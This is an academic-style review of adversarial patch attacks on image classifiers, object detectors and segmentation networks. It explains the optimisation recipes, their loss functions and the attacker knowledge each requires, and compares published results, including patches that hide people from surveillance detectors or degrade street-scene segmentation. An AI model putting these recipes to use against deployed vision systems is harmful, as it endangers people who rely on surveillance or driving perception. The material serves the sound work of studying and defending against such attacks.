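# Adversarial patch attacks on deep networks and what they assume about the target

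## What is an adversarial patch, and how is one made?

An adversarial patch is a small region of computed pixels that makes a neural network give wrong output. An attacker prints it and puts it in view of a camera, or pastes it into an image file. A network that had named the main object correctly then names something else, or a detector misses a person in plain view. People see a conspicuous, abstract sticker and still recognise everything around it.

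*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for image classifiers, and most later patches use some version of its method. In its usual form, the method requires the attacker to have the network's weights, knowledge of its task, labels for that task, and images like those the network will process. Much of the later research tries to remove one or more of these requirements.

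### The network and the attacker

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, scaled in the examples below from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network can be thought of as two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the pixels into features, which are long lists of internal values that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. The head turns the features into the output of one task. A classification head gives one class for the whole image, a detection head draws labelled boxes around objects, and a segmentation head gives a class to every pixel.

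Engineers often reuse one encoder for several heads. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on unlabeled images, then froze its weights and got leading results in both detection and segmentation. One pass through the encoder can serve several tasks, which saves a lot of computation but also makes those tasks depend on the same features.

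A patch attack is an evasion attack, meaning it changes the input to a trained network but not the network's training or weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, contrasts this with poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. NIST also counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, but treating it separately is better because developers often publish a network's weights without its training images. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights, and may or may not be able to send the network images and see its outputs.

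In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image after the camera has taken it. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the scene before the camera photographs it, for example by sticking a printed sheet on a wall. Researchers test many patches only digitally, using software to paste them into images, and a patch usually loses some of its effect when it is printed and placed in a real scene.

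### Faint noise everywhere, or a few pixels set freely

Before 2017 most research on evasion dealt with adversarial noise, a faint change spread over the whole image in which no pixel moves by more than a small bound, usually written ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such noise in a single step. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient of the network's error for every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by ε in that direction. With a bound no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, they changed the class that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. (This is the panda that became a gibbon, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reprint in their review.)

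Their explanation is that small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size w. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × w × n. This total grows with n even though the bound ε stays fixed, so in a large image, changes too small to see can produce a large change in the score.

A toy case shows what a patch does differently. Take 100 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1.

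- Noise may move every pixel by up to 0.03. If the attacker raises the pixels with weight +1 and lowers the others, the score moves by 100 × 0.03 = 3.0.
- A patch may touch only five pixels but may set them to anything between 0 and 1. If they start at mid-grey, 0.5, the attacker sets them to 1 where the weight is +1 and to 0 where it is −1, and the score moves by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

So changing five pixels produces most of the score change that changing a hundred does, and changing a sixth would make the two equal. If the network answers "cat" below zero and "dog" above, either change is enough to switch its answer from "cat" to "dog" for a picture that scores −2. In both cases the effect depends on how the change is computed as well as on its size. Noise of the same 0.03 with randomly chosen signs would typically move the score by only about 0.3, because most of the effects of the individual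 pixels cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for one gradient step to work when the changes are tiny. A patch pixel may change by half the brightness range or more, and the gradient changes over that distance, so patch makers take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

Adding noise and placing a patch differ more in practice than in their mathematics. To add noise, an attacker must control every pixel, which usually means breaking into the system behind the camera, whereas a patch needs only a small area of surface that the camera can see. Anyone can notice a patch, but Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that a person who did notice it might mistake it for art.

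The operation that puts a patch into an image is simple:

x′ = x(1 − m) + pm

Here x is the original image, p is the patch laid on a canvas of the same size, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Noise is instead added to the original pixels, giving x′ = x + δ, where no element of δ is larger than ε in size.

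The pasting formula lets p take any values an image can hold. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, enforce this limit by clipping the patch to the range 0 to 1 after every step, which is common practice. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, also tried removing the limit, and compared the result to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Patches made this way work better but can't be printed.

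The formula uses only sums and products, so a gradient computed at the network's output can pass back through it to the pixels of the patch.

### The method of 2017

Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that was universal, meaning the same pattern would work on any photograph and at any position, and targeted, meaning it would make a classifier output a class they had picked in advance.

A patch applicator, A(p, x, l, t), applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch p and then pastes the result into an image x at location l.

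The other is the quantity to maximise. If ŷ is the class the attacker wants, the finished patch p̂ is

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

P(ŷ | …) is the probability that the network gives to the wanted class for the patched image. E is the expectation, or average, over images drawn at random from a training set and over random locations and transformations. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts for as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the images on which the patch is still failing have the most influence on the optimisation.

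Averaging over random transformations while optimising is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to make altered objects that keep their effect from many viewpoints, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Their method also kept the altered object close in appearance to the original. Brown and colleagues say in the workshop version of their paper that they dropped this limit.

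Nobody can compute the average exactly, since there are endlessly many combinations of image, position and angle. The procedure samples them instead:

1. Start from some patch, for instance random pixels.
2. Draw a handful of training images, and for each one a random position, angle and size.
3. Paste the patch in, run the images through the network, and average the log-probability of the wanted class.
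4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to the pixels of the patch, and move them a small step in the direction that raises it (gradient ascent). Clip them to valid values.
5. Go back to step 2 until the average stops rising.

Making an adversarial patch uses the same optimization process that fits a network's weights to its training images, but it adjusts a few pixels and leaves the weights fixed.

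Making a patch does not take many images. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, used this recipe to publish ten patches for testing classifiers, each 50 × 50 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, or about 5% of the area. They made each patch with 5,000 passes over 20 photographs, rotating the patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way and shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre.

An experiment by Karmon and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the averaging. They first optimised each patch for one image and one fixed position, covering 2% of the picture and avoiding the main object. The network's top prediction was the target class in 91% of attempts, but moving such a patch by a single pixel was enough to bring the original class back. They then optimised over 100 images and random positions, and tested on 100 new images. The target class came first in 89% of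 cases with unrestricted pixel values, and in 74% with values that a real image can hold. Without the averaging, the patch depends on one exact arrangement of pixels, so it would be useless on a wall.

The averaging covers only the transformations the attacker included. Brown and colleagues printed a patch in their paper for readers to try and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

"Adversarial Patch" also describes disguised patches, made by penalizing departures from a tie-dye pattern and applying a mask in the shape of a peace sign. The disguise brings back some of the restriction that keeps adversarial noise faint. It also makes the patch less effective, but the attacker can compensate by making the patch larger.

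### What the experiments found

Two measures are needed to read the results. Accuracy is the share of images to which the network gives the correct class. Targeted success rate is the share of patched images to which it gives the class the attacker chose:

targeted success rate = (number of patched images classified as ŷ) / (number of patched images)

A patch can greatly reduce accuracy and still have a targeted success rate near zero if the errors scatter over many classes. When Pintor and colleagues tried their patches on three networks trained to withstand adversarial noise, accuracy fell about as much as it did on ordinary networks, but targeted success stayed close to zero. Papers that report only "attack success" may mean either measure.

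Brown and colleagues measured targeted success on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared three conditions. In the single-model condition, they made the patch on one network and tested it on the same one. In the ensemble condition, they made one patch on all five networks and averaged its success over them. In the held-out condition, they made the patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. Only the held-out condition gives evidence about an unknown target. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images, enough to estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points.

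A picture of a real toaster, pasted into the scene, served as a control. It was needed because the computed patches look somewhat like their target class, so one could argue that the network was correctly recognising a toaster. The real toaster did much worse than patches of the same size, so resemblance cannot fully explain why the patches work.

Larger patches succeeded more often. Karmon and colleagues estimate that the white-box patches needed to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases, and that a disguised patch needed to cover about 35%. Brown and colleagues stress that a universal, targeted patch for an unseen network must be far larger than the change needed to cause an error of any kind on one known image. Earlier researchers had caused such errors by changing a single pixel in 32 × 32 images.

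The demonstration that made the paper famous is a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 gave "banana" a probability of 97%. With the printed sticker on the table, it gave "toaster" 99%. This is a white-box result because the sticker came from the ensemble condition, and VGG16 was one of the five networks in the ensemble.

The paper reports one test against a real unknown target, a third-party image-recognition phone app called Demitasse. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing. The test can't show whether they are right, because it didn't separate printing losses from the effect of an unfamiliar network.

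A patch's success rate depends heavily on the class the attacker wants. Using patches that covered 2% of the image, Karmon and colleagues later got pictures of bananas classified as "baseball" 98% of the time and as "volcano" 6% of the time. They guess that a class with a recognisable local texture fits into a small square more easily than one that depends on the layout of a whole scene.

The other is position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took the ready-made ImageNet patches and tried them at positions two pixels apart all over the image, counting any wrong class as a success. At a random position, the patch aimed at "plate" made a ResNet-50 err on 39% of the images it had classified correctly before. If the attacker could pick the worst position for each image, the figure was 84%. Even shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, the patch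 had some position that caused an error on 69% of images. (The paper gives this size as 2% of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%.)

The worst-position figures are best read as an upper bound on the patch's effect. Among thousands of possible positions, one may cover the part of the object that the classifier relies on, in which case the computed pattern contributes little. An attacker who sticks a patch on a wall gets a result closer to the figure for random placement.

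### Salience, and a prediction about detectors

Brown and colleagues believe a patch can override a real object, such as a banana, because of how classification works. A photograph may contain several items, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to detect the most salient item and output its label. They think the patch's features are far more salient than those of any real object, so the network outputs the patch's label instead.

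Karmon and colleagues doubted this salience explanation and looked for evidence in the gradients. They took a patched image that the network got wrong, changed all its pixels step by step until the original class came back, and looked at where the changes had fallen. If the patch alone had determined the decision, the changes should have fallen inside it. Often as much of the change fell outside the patch as inside, and in some cases, such as a patch aimed at "iPod", most of it fell outside. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), treats this as refuting the salience claim. That seems too strong. Strengthening the features of the original class can bring that class back whatever caused the mistake, so the pixels that are easiest to repair need not be the ones that caused it. Karmon and colleagues were also studying smaller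 patches than Brown's, made with an objective that explicitly pushed the original class down as well as the new one up. The evidence does show that salience is not the only way a patch can work.

Brown and colleagues predicted from the salience account that detectors and segmentation networks would label a toaster patch as a toaster and that the patch would not affect the rest of the image, because these networks do not have to choose one item per picture. Later contextual patches, which affect objects they do not touch, contradicted this prediction. Saha and colleagues put one in the corner of the image, covering less than 6% of its area, and a detector missed objects elsewhere in the scene.

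### Measuring damage to detection and segmentation

Testing such a prediction requires measures that cover a whole scene. These measures are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. In an example from the introductory text *Deep Learning and Machine Learning* (2024), a true box of 50 square pixels and a predicted box of 60 share 30, so their IoU is 30 / (50 + 60 − 30) = 0.375.

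The usual measure for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU between the pixels the network assigns to a class and the pixels that truly belong to it, averaged over all classes.

For detection, the metric is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box that no other prediction has claimed, with an intersection over union (IoU) above some threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. For each class, the evaluator sorts the boxes by the detector's confidence, highest first, and records the precision of the list up to each correct box. Average precision, in its simplest form, is the mean of these values over all true objects, counting zero for each object the detector missed. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all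 classes.

Models score well below 100% on both measures even on clean images, so a score under attack means little without the clean score. Siméoni and colleagues reported a mAP of 66.1 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and an mIoU of 63.0 on the segmentation benchmark ADE20k, and presented both as the state of the art in 2025.

A patch can also lower mAP without hiding any objects. Suppose three people are in view and the detector's boxes, ranked by confidence, are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The precisions at the three hits are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. If a patch then adds two false boxes at the top of the list, the precisions become 1/3, 2/4 and 3/6, and the average drops to 0.44, although the detector still finds all three people. If the patch had hidden the third person instead, which is the dangerous failure, the average would have dropped only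 to 0.67. Saha and colleagues therefore deleted all false boxes at the patch's location before computing mAP, so that the remaining drop came from real objects that the detector no longer found.

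## What does the usual patch attack assume about its target?

Patch attacks on very different networks solve the same optimisation problem. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, write it in a general form, which for a patch p is

p̂ = argmax over p of L_task(F, x, y, p)

F is the whole network, encoder and head together, x is an image, and y is its label. The task loss, L_task, measures how far the network's output on the patched image is from y. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises this loss, usually averaged over many images. The objective of Brown and colleagues has the same form, except that y is the class the attacker wants and the attacker minimises the loss.

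Each symbol stands for something the attacker must have:

- For F, the architecture and weights, which the gradients depend on.
- For L_task, the task and the exact format of the network's output.
- For y, labels for the attacker's images.
- For x, images similar to those the target will process. (Noise computed for a single picture requires that very picture in advance. A universal patch needs only pictures of the same kind.)

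F also covers any processing the system applies to an image before it reaches the encoder. *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on robot policies, separately lists the attacker's knowledge of how the robot's software normalises images and combines its camera views.

Few real attackers would have all of this. Pintor and colleagues think an attacker most likely lacks full access to the target and can't even query it a few hundred times. Researchers still often assume full knowledge because it gives the worst case. *IPG* (2025), which presents a method of producing patches for training more robust detectors, argues that a defender can't tell how much an attacker knows, so it is safest to prepare for one who knows everything. Assuming full knowledge is a sensible way to test a defence, but it shows little about how likely an attack is. Some papers make the patch with full knowledge of one network and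 then test it on others, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) does with person detectors.

### Three meanings of "known labels"

An attacker can "know the labels" in three senses, and papers do not always distinguish them. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reprints the objective of Brown and colleagues and describes the class in it as the true label. Taken literally, this objective would produce a patch that makes the classifier more accurate.

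True labels are the correct descriptions of what the attacker's own images show. The work needed to produce them depends on the task. A classifier needs one label per image, and a detector needs a box and a class for every object. A segmentation network needs a class for every pixel, or about 2.1 million labels for a 1024 × 2048 image.

The target network can only output classes on its list. A detector trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of annotated photographs, can't output "toaster", whatever the patch looks like.

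A chosen target class is one entry from that list, the one the attacker wants the network to output.

A targeted attack on a classifier needs the target class but no true labels, since the loss contains only the class the attacker wants. Pintor and colleagues did leave out photographs that already showed the target class, but this requires knowing only that a picture does not contain that class. The attacker's own network need not have the same classes as the target classifier. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, attacked classifiers that had no classes in common with the network they used to compute the attack. They worked out which of their own classes corresponded to which of the target classifier's, then imitated those closest to the class they wanted. This still requires knowing the target classifier's classes, and they tested it with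 noise over the whole image, not patches.

An untargeted attack needs a label to push the network away from. This is normally the true label, but the network's own prediction on the clean image works almost as well. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the label's probability, here about 0.1. If a patch lowers the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6. The attacker can calculate this loss without knowing that the picture shows a cat, because the network's output already gives the label "cat". The predicted and true labels are identical whenever the network is right, which for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet is about three images in four. On the remaining images the prediction is already wrong before the attack, although the patch might correct it by accident.

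The advice to use the network's prediction comes from research on defences. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on images altered by the fast gradient sign method and found that it did better on altered images than on clean ones. They believe the classifier had learned to recognise traces of the true label in noise computed from that label. They advised replacing the true label with the most likely predicted one, or comparing the network's full set of probabilities before and after the change. They studied noise rather than patches, but the substitution does not depend on the shape of the change. An attacker with white-box access can run the network on any image, so true class labels are the easiest of the four requirements to give up.

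### Classification

A classifier is the simplest target, because its output is a single list of probabilities and cross-entropy uses one entry of it. A targeted attack minimises the loss for the target class. Pintor and colleagues note that replacing the target class with the true label and reversing the sign of the loss makes the attack untargeted.

Untargeted and targeted goals can differ a lot in practice. *CAAP* (2026) attacks palmprint recognition, where each class is a person. An untargeted patch on the palm only has to make the system return a wrong identity, while a targeted one has to make it return a specific person's.

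### Detection

A detector considers many regions of an image and decides whether each contains an object and what that object is. Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors that Liu and colleagues attacked, generates about 20,000 regions. When they pasted a toaster patch made for classifiers into a scene, the detector still recognised every object. They concluded that a patch for detectors has to attack the predicted classes and bounding boxes together.

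The DPatch method uses the detector's own training loss, which combines class errors and box position errors. It pastes the patch into an image and defines the correct answer as a single box around the patch, with a class such as "tv". It then adjusts the patch's pixels to bring the detector's output closer to this false answer, in which the patch is the only object detected. For the untargeted version, the paper's formula contains the true classes and boxes of the real objects, but the training procedure it describes uses the patch's own box with the class set to 0, so it needs no annotations.

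A "tv" patch of 20 × 20 pixels reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 0.98%. Labarbarie and colleagues attribute the success of such patches to false boxes at the patch. That can't fully explain this result, because a false "tv" box lowers average precision only for televisions, and the scores for bikes, birds and buses also fell to nearly zero. The choice of class mattered, as it does for classifiers: a "boat" patch left the mAP at 33.5%. (For YOLO, the other detector, the paper gives an mAP of 0 under the untargeted patch, but the mean of its own per-class figures is about 3.4%.)

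A more serious weakness of these numbers is that, according to *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), Liu and colleagues never clipped the patch to the range of values an image can hold. DPatch therefore shows how to write a loss for a detector, but not how much damage a printable patch would do.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, wanted to hide people, using a board about 40 cm square held in front of the body. Their target, YOLOv2, divides the image into a grid and predicts five candidate boxes in each cell. Every box comes with an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains any object at all, and a score for each class. They tried three losses: the objectness score, the score for "person", and the product of the two. (Extra terms favoured smooth patterns and printable colours.)

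The patch trained to lower objectness worked best. The detector still found 26% of the people it had found without a patch, compared with 78% for the class-score patch and 87% for a square of random noise. Using the class score also made the patch depend on the target's list of classes. One patch, trained to lower the product of the two scores, looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues expect such a patch to transfer less well to a detector that has no class for teddy bears.

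The attack of Thys and colleagues needs no annotated images. They ran the detector on ordinary photographs of pedestrians, took the boxes it drew as the locations of people, and pasted the patch at the centre of each box. Any footage would work, including footage from the place the attacker wants to enter. Attacks on classifiers can similarly use the classifier's prediction in place of the true label.

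The corner patch of Saha and colleagues hides objects of one chosen class. They selected images in which no such object overlapped the patch. They maximised the cross-entropy loss for that class, summed over the grid locations annotated as containing such an object. They did not target objectness, because they wanted the detector to miss real objects, not to detect false ones. The method as published needs the objects' true classes and locations.

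They made one patch per class on half the images and tested it on the other half. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.9% to 56.2%. The effect varied widely by class. The score for aeroplanes dropped from 79% to 30%, while the score for dining tables hardly changed. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, plain white and random-noise squares in the same corner had no effect, so covering the corner does not explain the drop.

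The proposed explanation is that YOLOv2 uses context. It processes the whole image in one pass, and its output at each location depends on distant pixels. To test this, Saha and colleagues trained a version of the network in which the later layers could not combine information from neighbouring locations. The patch had no effect on this version, which had an mAP of 59.6% with and without it. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the changed network was also much worse at detecting objects in clean images, which shows how much accuracy YOLOv2 gets from context.

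### Segmentation

Averaging cross-entropy over all pixels, the obvious loss for attacking segmentation, works poorly. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) explains that the attacker has to change 100,000 or more decisions at once, but cross-entropy keeps rewarding further damage to pixels that are already wrong. The gradient with respect to a pixel's score for its correct class has size 1 minus the probability of that class. A pixel that is still right, with probability 0.9 on the correct class, contributes 0.1, while one that is already wrong, with probability 0.01 on the correct class, contributes 0.99. Most of the optimisation therefore goes into pixels that are already misclassified.

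In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues leave out the pixels under the patch and divide the rest into those the network still classifies correctly and those it already gets wrong. They compute a gradient for each group, scale both to the same length, and add them with weights γ and 1 − γ, where γ is the share of pixels that are still correct. If 900 of 1,000 pixels are still correct, their gradient gets 90% of the weight, and this falls to 20% when only 200 are left.

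This loss converged after about 25 passes over the training images when the patch was moved and resized at random on the network ICNet. The plain loss was still improving slowly after 200 passes, or nearly six hours. The largest patches, 300 × 600 pixels, covered about 9% of a street scene. One of them reduced the mIoU of another network, BiSeNet, from 69% to 19%. A random pattern of the same size reduced it to 54%, so the computed pattern accounts for the remaining 35 points of the drop.

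Nesti and colleagues used 250 street photographs with every pixel labeled with its true class. They used the labels to determine which pixels the network still classified correctly, but could in principle have used the network's own segmentation of the clean image instead.

### Why a loss cannot move between tasks

An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 numbers. For a 416 × 416 image, YOLOv2 predicts five boxes in each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. With 20 classes, each box has 25 numbers (four for its position and size, one for objectness and 20 for the classes), so the full output has 21,125 numbers. A segmentation network outputs class probabilities for every pixel.

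An attack's loss is calculated from particular numbers in the target's output, so it is undefined for a model that doesn't produce them. The toaster loss uses the probability that the whole image shows a toaster, which YOLOv2 doesn't output. Thys and colleagues minimize an objectness score, which a classifier doesn't have. An attacker who doesn't know the output format can't write down the loss, and so has no gradient to follow.

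Once a patch is finished, anyone can test it on any network by pasting it into an input image. Liu and colleagues tested the toaster patch this way. Sharma and colleagues say that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors because a detector has many regions to attack, whereas a classifier makes one decision. Liu and colleagues gave much the same reason.

### Assumptions outside the formula

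The formula assumes the patch has been pasted into the image, but someone has to decide where it goes and how large it appears. Position made little difference to DPatch. Liu and colleagues reported an mAP of 25.1% with a patch trained and tested in the corner, and 25.5% with one they moved around at random. Position mattered much more for the patch that Thys and colleagues trained at the centre of each person. They found that most failures came when it was off-centre. Saha and colleagues tested their patch only in the corner they had trained it for.

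Attackers can use what they know about the location. In one of their attacks, Nesti and colleagues assume a particular billboard and use the camera's position and optics to compute how it will appear in each frame. A driving simulator supplied the geometry, which a real attacker would have to get by measuring or modeling the street. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) restricts the attacker to existing billboards and bus-shelter panels, which is more realistic but leaves the attacker less choice.

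A patch's apparent size depends on its distance from the camera. Thys and colleagues scaled the patch in proportion to the person and then varied its size further at random, and Nesti and colleagues varied the size by 20% either way. On BiSeNet, the mIoU was 19% with their largest patch and 45% with one half as wide and half as tall, which covered about 2% of the image.

The word "patch" covers both digital and physical attacks, so it doesn't specify whether the attacker can edit pixels. In *CAAP* the attacker sticks a printed patch on the palm and can't touch the scanner. In *TAPDreamer* the attacker replaces pixels in a fixed region of the image before the encoder processes it.

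Most attacks assume that no defence is running, though *CAAP* is unusual in stating this. Saha and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters by blurring each image before detection, which raised the mAP under attack from 56.2% to 71.5%. When they optimised a new patch with the blur included, the mAP fell to 53.3%, so the blur protected the detector only against an attacker who didn't know about it.

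The 2026 driving study assumes an attacker who can query the target but doesn't have its weights, and who designs the patch on openly available models. An attacker who has the weights can run the network privately and doesn't need to query the target.

### Comparing attacks by their requirements

Labarbarie and colleagues compared six kinds of attack by what each requires. Their table uses plus, minus and "approximately equal" signs, which appear here as yes, no and partly.

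| Attack | Knowledge of the network | Knowledge of the target image or dataset | Knowledge of the task | Access to pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial noise | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Black-box noise | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Universal noise | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Patch | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Feature-space noise | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Feature-space patch (their own) | yes | no | no | no |

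The paper's own attack disturbs the encoder's features, so it doesn't need the task loss. It still needs the network's weights, so the description "almost no requirement" is an overstatement.

The table has no column for position, size, defences or labels. Labarbarie and colleagues tested their patches at the same position they had trained them for, a requirement the table does not record. Without a column for labels, the attacks of Thys and of Saha would get identical rows, although only one of them needs annotated images. The table also has a single row for "black box" attackers, which according to a footnote includes both those who can query the network and those who can't.

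The table below lists these points for the original patch and the four attacks described here. It shows what each attack needed as published, though the underlying idea may require less.

| Assumption | Brown and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Thys and colleagues | Saha and colleagues | Nesti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | classification | detection | detection | detection | segmentation |
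| Weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Output used in the loss | class probabilities | classes and boxes | objectness, in the best version | class scores where objects stand | class probabilities of every pixel |
| True labels | no | no, as trained | no | class and location | class of every pixel |
| Class the attacker picks | class to output | class to output, if targeted | "person", to select boxes | class to hide | none |
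| Images | ImageNet | Pascal VOC | pedestrians | Pascal VOC, with the chosen class | street scenes |
| Position | random | corner or random | centre of the person | corner | near the centre, or a known billboard |
| Apparent size | varied | fixed | scaled to the person, then varied | fixed | varied by 20%, or computed for the billboard |
| Pixel editing | pasted and printed | pasted, with values no image can hold | pasted and printed | pasted | pasted, simulated and printed |
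| Defence | none | none | none | none, then a known blur or patch detector | none |
| Queries to the target | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

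## Can a patch work when its maker does not know the task?

A loss computed from a network's output is tied to one task, but the encoder's features have the same format whatever task the head performs. An attacker who has the encoder can therefore compute a loss from the features alone. Labarbarie and colleagues did this with their 2022 "carpet-bombing patch", which reduced a classifier's accuracy to almost zero and substantially degraded a detector and a segmentation network. But they needed each encoder's exact weights and made a separate patch for each network.

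### A loss computed from the features

Researchers had attacked features before, mostly with adversarial noise that they hoped would transfer to unknown networks. Labarbarie and colleagues write the usual objective for such noise as a sum to be maximised:

L_task + η × L_feature

L_task needs the head and the label. L_feature measures how far the noise moves the encoder's features, and η sets how much that counts. They replaced the noise with a patch and dropped L_task, which leaves

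L_feature(f, x, p) = Σ_l Σ_k ‖ (f_l(x′)_k − f_l(x)_k) ⊙ m_l ‖₂

Here f is the encoder, x is the clean image, and x′ is the same image with the patch p pasted in. The term f_l(x)_k is the k-th feature map of layer l, a coarse grid of numbers giving the strength of one feature at each place in the image. The mask m_l is 0 on the cells under the patch and 1 elsewhere, the reverse of the mask used for pasting. The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.

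For example, a layer might have two feature maps of four cells each, with the patch covering the first cell of each map. If the patch changes the first map by 9, 3, 4 and 0, and the second by 7, 0, 0 and 2, the mask removes the changes in the covered cells, 9 and 7. The first map then contributes √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the second contributes 2, so the loss is 7.

With the mask, a patch can raise the loss only by changing features outside its own area. Otherwise, almost any bright pattern could get a high loss just by producing strange features where it sits. The mask favours deep layers, because a cell there depends on much more of the image. A cell in an early layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, so a patch could affect only a thin rim around itself.

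The formula contains no head and no label y. The usual attack needs the label to define the correct answer that the patch should push the output away from. This attack uses the features of the clean image instead, and the attacker can get those from an unlabelled photograph by running it through the encoder.

Because the distances are not squared, the gradient of each distance with respect to its map always has size 1. In the example, both maps therefore have equal weight in the patch's update, although the first has already changed more. With squared distances, the first would have 2.5 times the weight of the second. But within one map, the cells that have already changed most get the most weight, and these are likely to be the cells next to the patch.

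Moving the features a long way does not guarantee a wrong answer. A ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps into 2,048 numbers, and its head multiplies them by a 1,000 × 2,048 table of weights to get the class scores. The 2,048 numbers can therefore move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. Without access to the head, the attacker doesn't know which directions these are. The method relies on making the disturbance large enough that some of it falls in directions the head does use, which is roughly what the name "carpet-bombing" refers to. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

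### How they made the patches

For the classifier and the detector, the optimisation starts from a black square. It records an image's clean features, pastes in the patch, and computes the loss. It then changes the patch's pixel values in the direction that raises the loss and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. After ten updates it moves to the next image, for 100,000 iterations in total. The procedure does not move, rotate or resize the patch, so it does not use EOT.

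The set-up differed from task to task:

| | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | YOLOv2 | BiSeNet |
| Layers in the loss | the last block of layers | the last layer of Darknet-19, YOLOv2's encoder | the last two layers of one module, the Context Path |
| Patch size in pixels | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 600 |
| Share of the image | about 5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
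| Position | top-left corner | top-left corner | centre |
| Images used to make the patch | 40,000 from ImageNet | Pascal VOC, with no object under the patch | 250 street scenes from Cityscapes |

(The first share assumes the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels. It would be 3.8% of a 256 × 256 image, the size that Labarbarie and colleagues give for ImageNet.)

They wanted to measure the patch's effect on the rest of the scene, so they tried to keep it from covering what the network had to recognise. For detection, they also discarded every box that overlapped the patch, as Saha and colleagues had done. For segmentation, they excluded the pixels under the patch from the score. They tested the patches on images that they had not used to make them.

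### Damage on the three tasks

They compared each patch with a published attack designed for the task in question. All figures are percentages.

| Network and measure | Clean | Carpet-bombing patch | Task-specific patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 76.06 | 0.69 | 0.17 (Brown and colleagues) |
| YOLOv2, mAP | 72.77 | 59.04 | 52.29 (Saha and colleagues) |
| BiSeNet, mIoU | 69.00 | 43.11 | 44.59 (Nesti and colleagues) |

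The classifier still labelled 69 of 10,000 images correctly under the patch made without knowledge of the task, and 17 under the task-specific patch. This is strong evidence that an attacker can do without the head and the labels. Both results are too close to zero to show much about which attack is stronger, and smaller patches would have separated them better.

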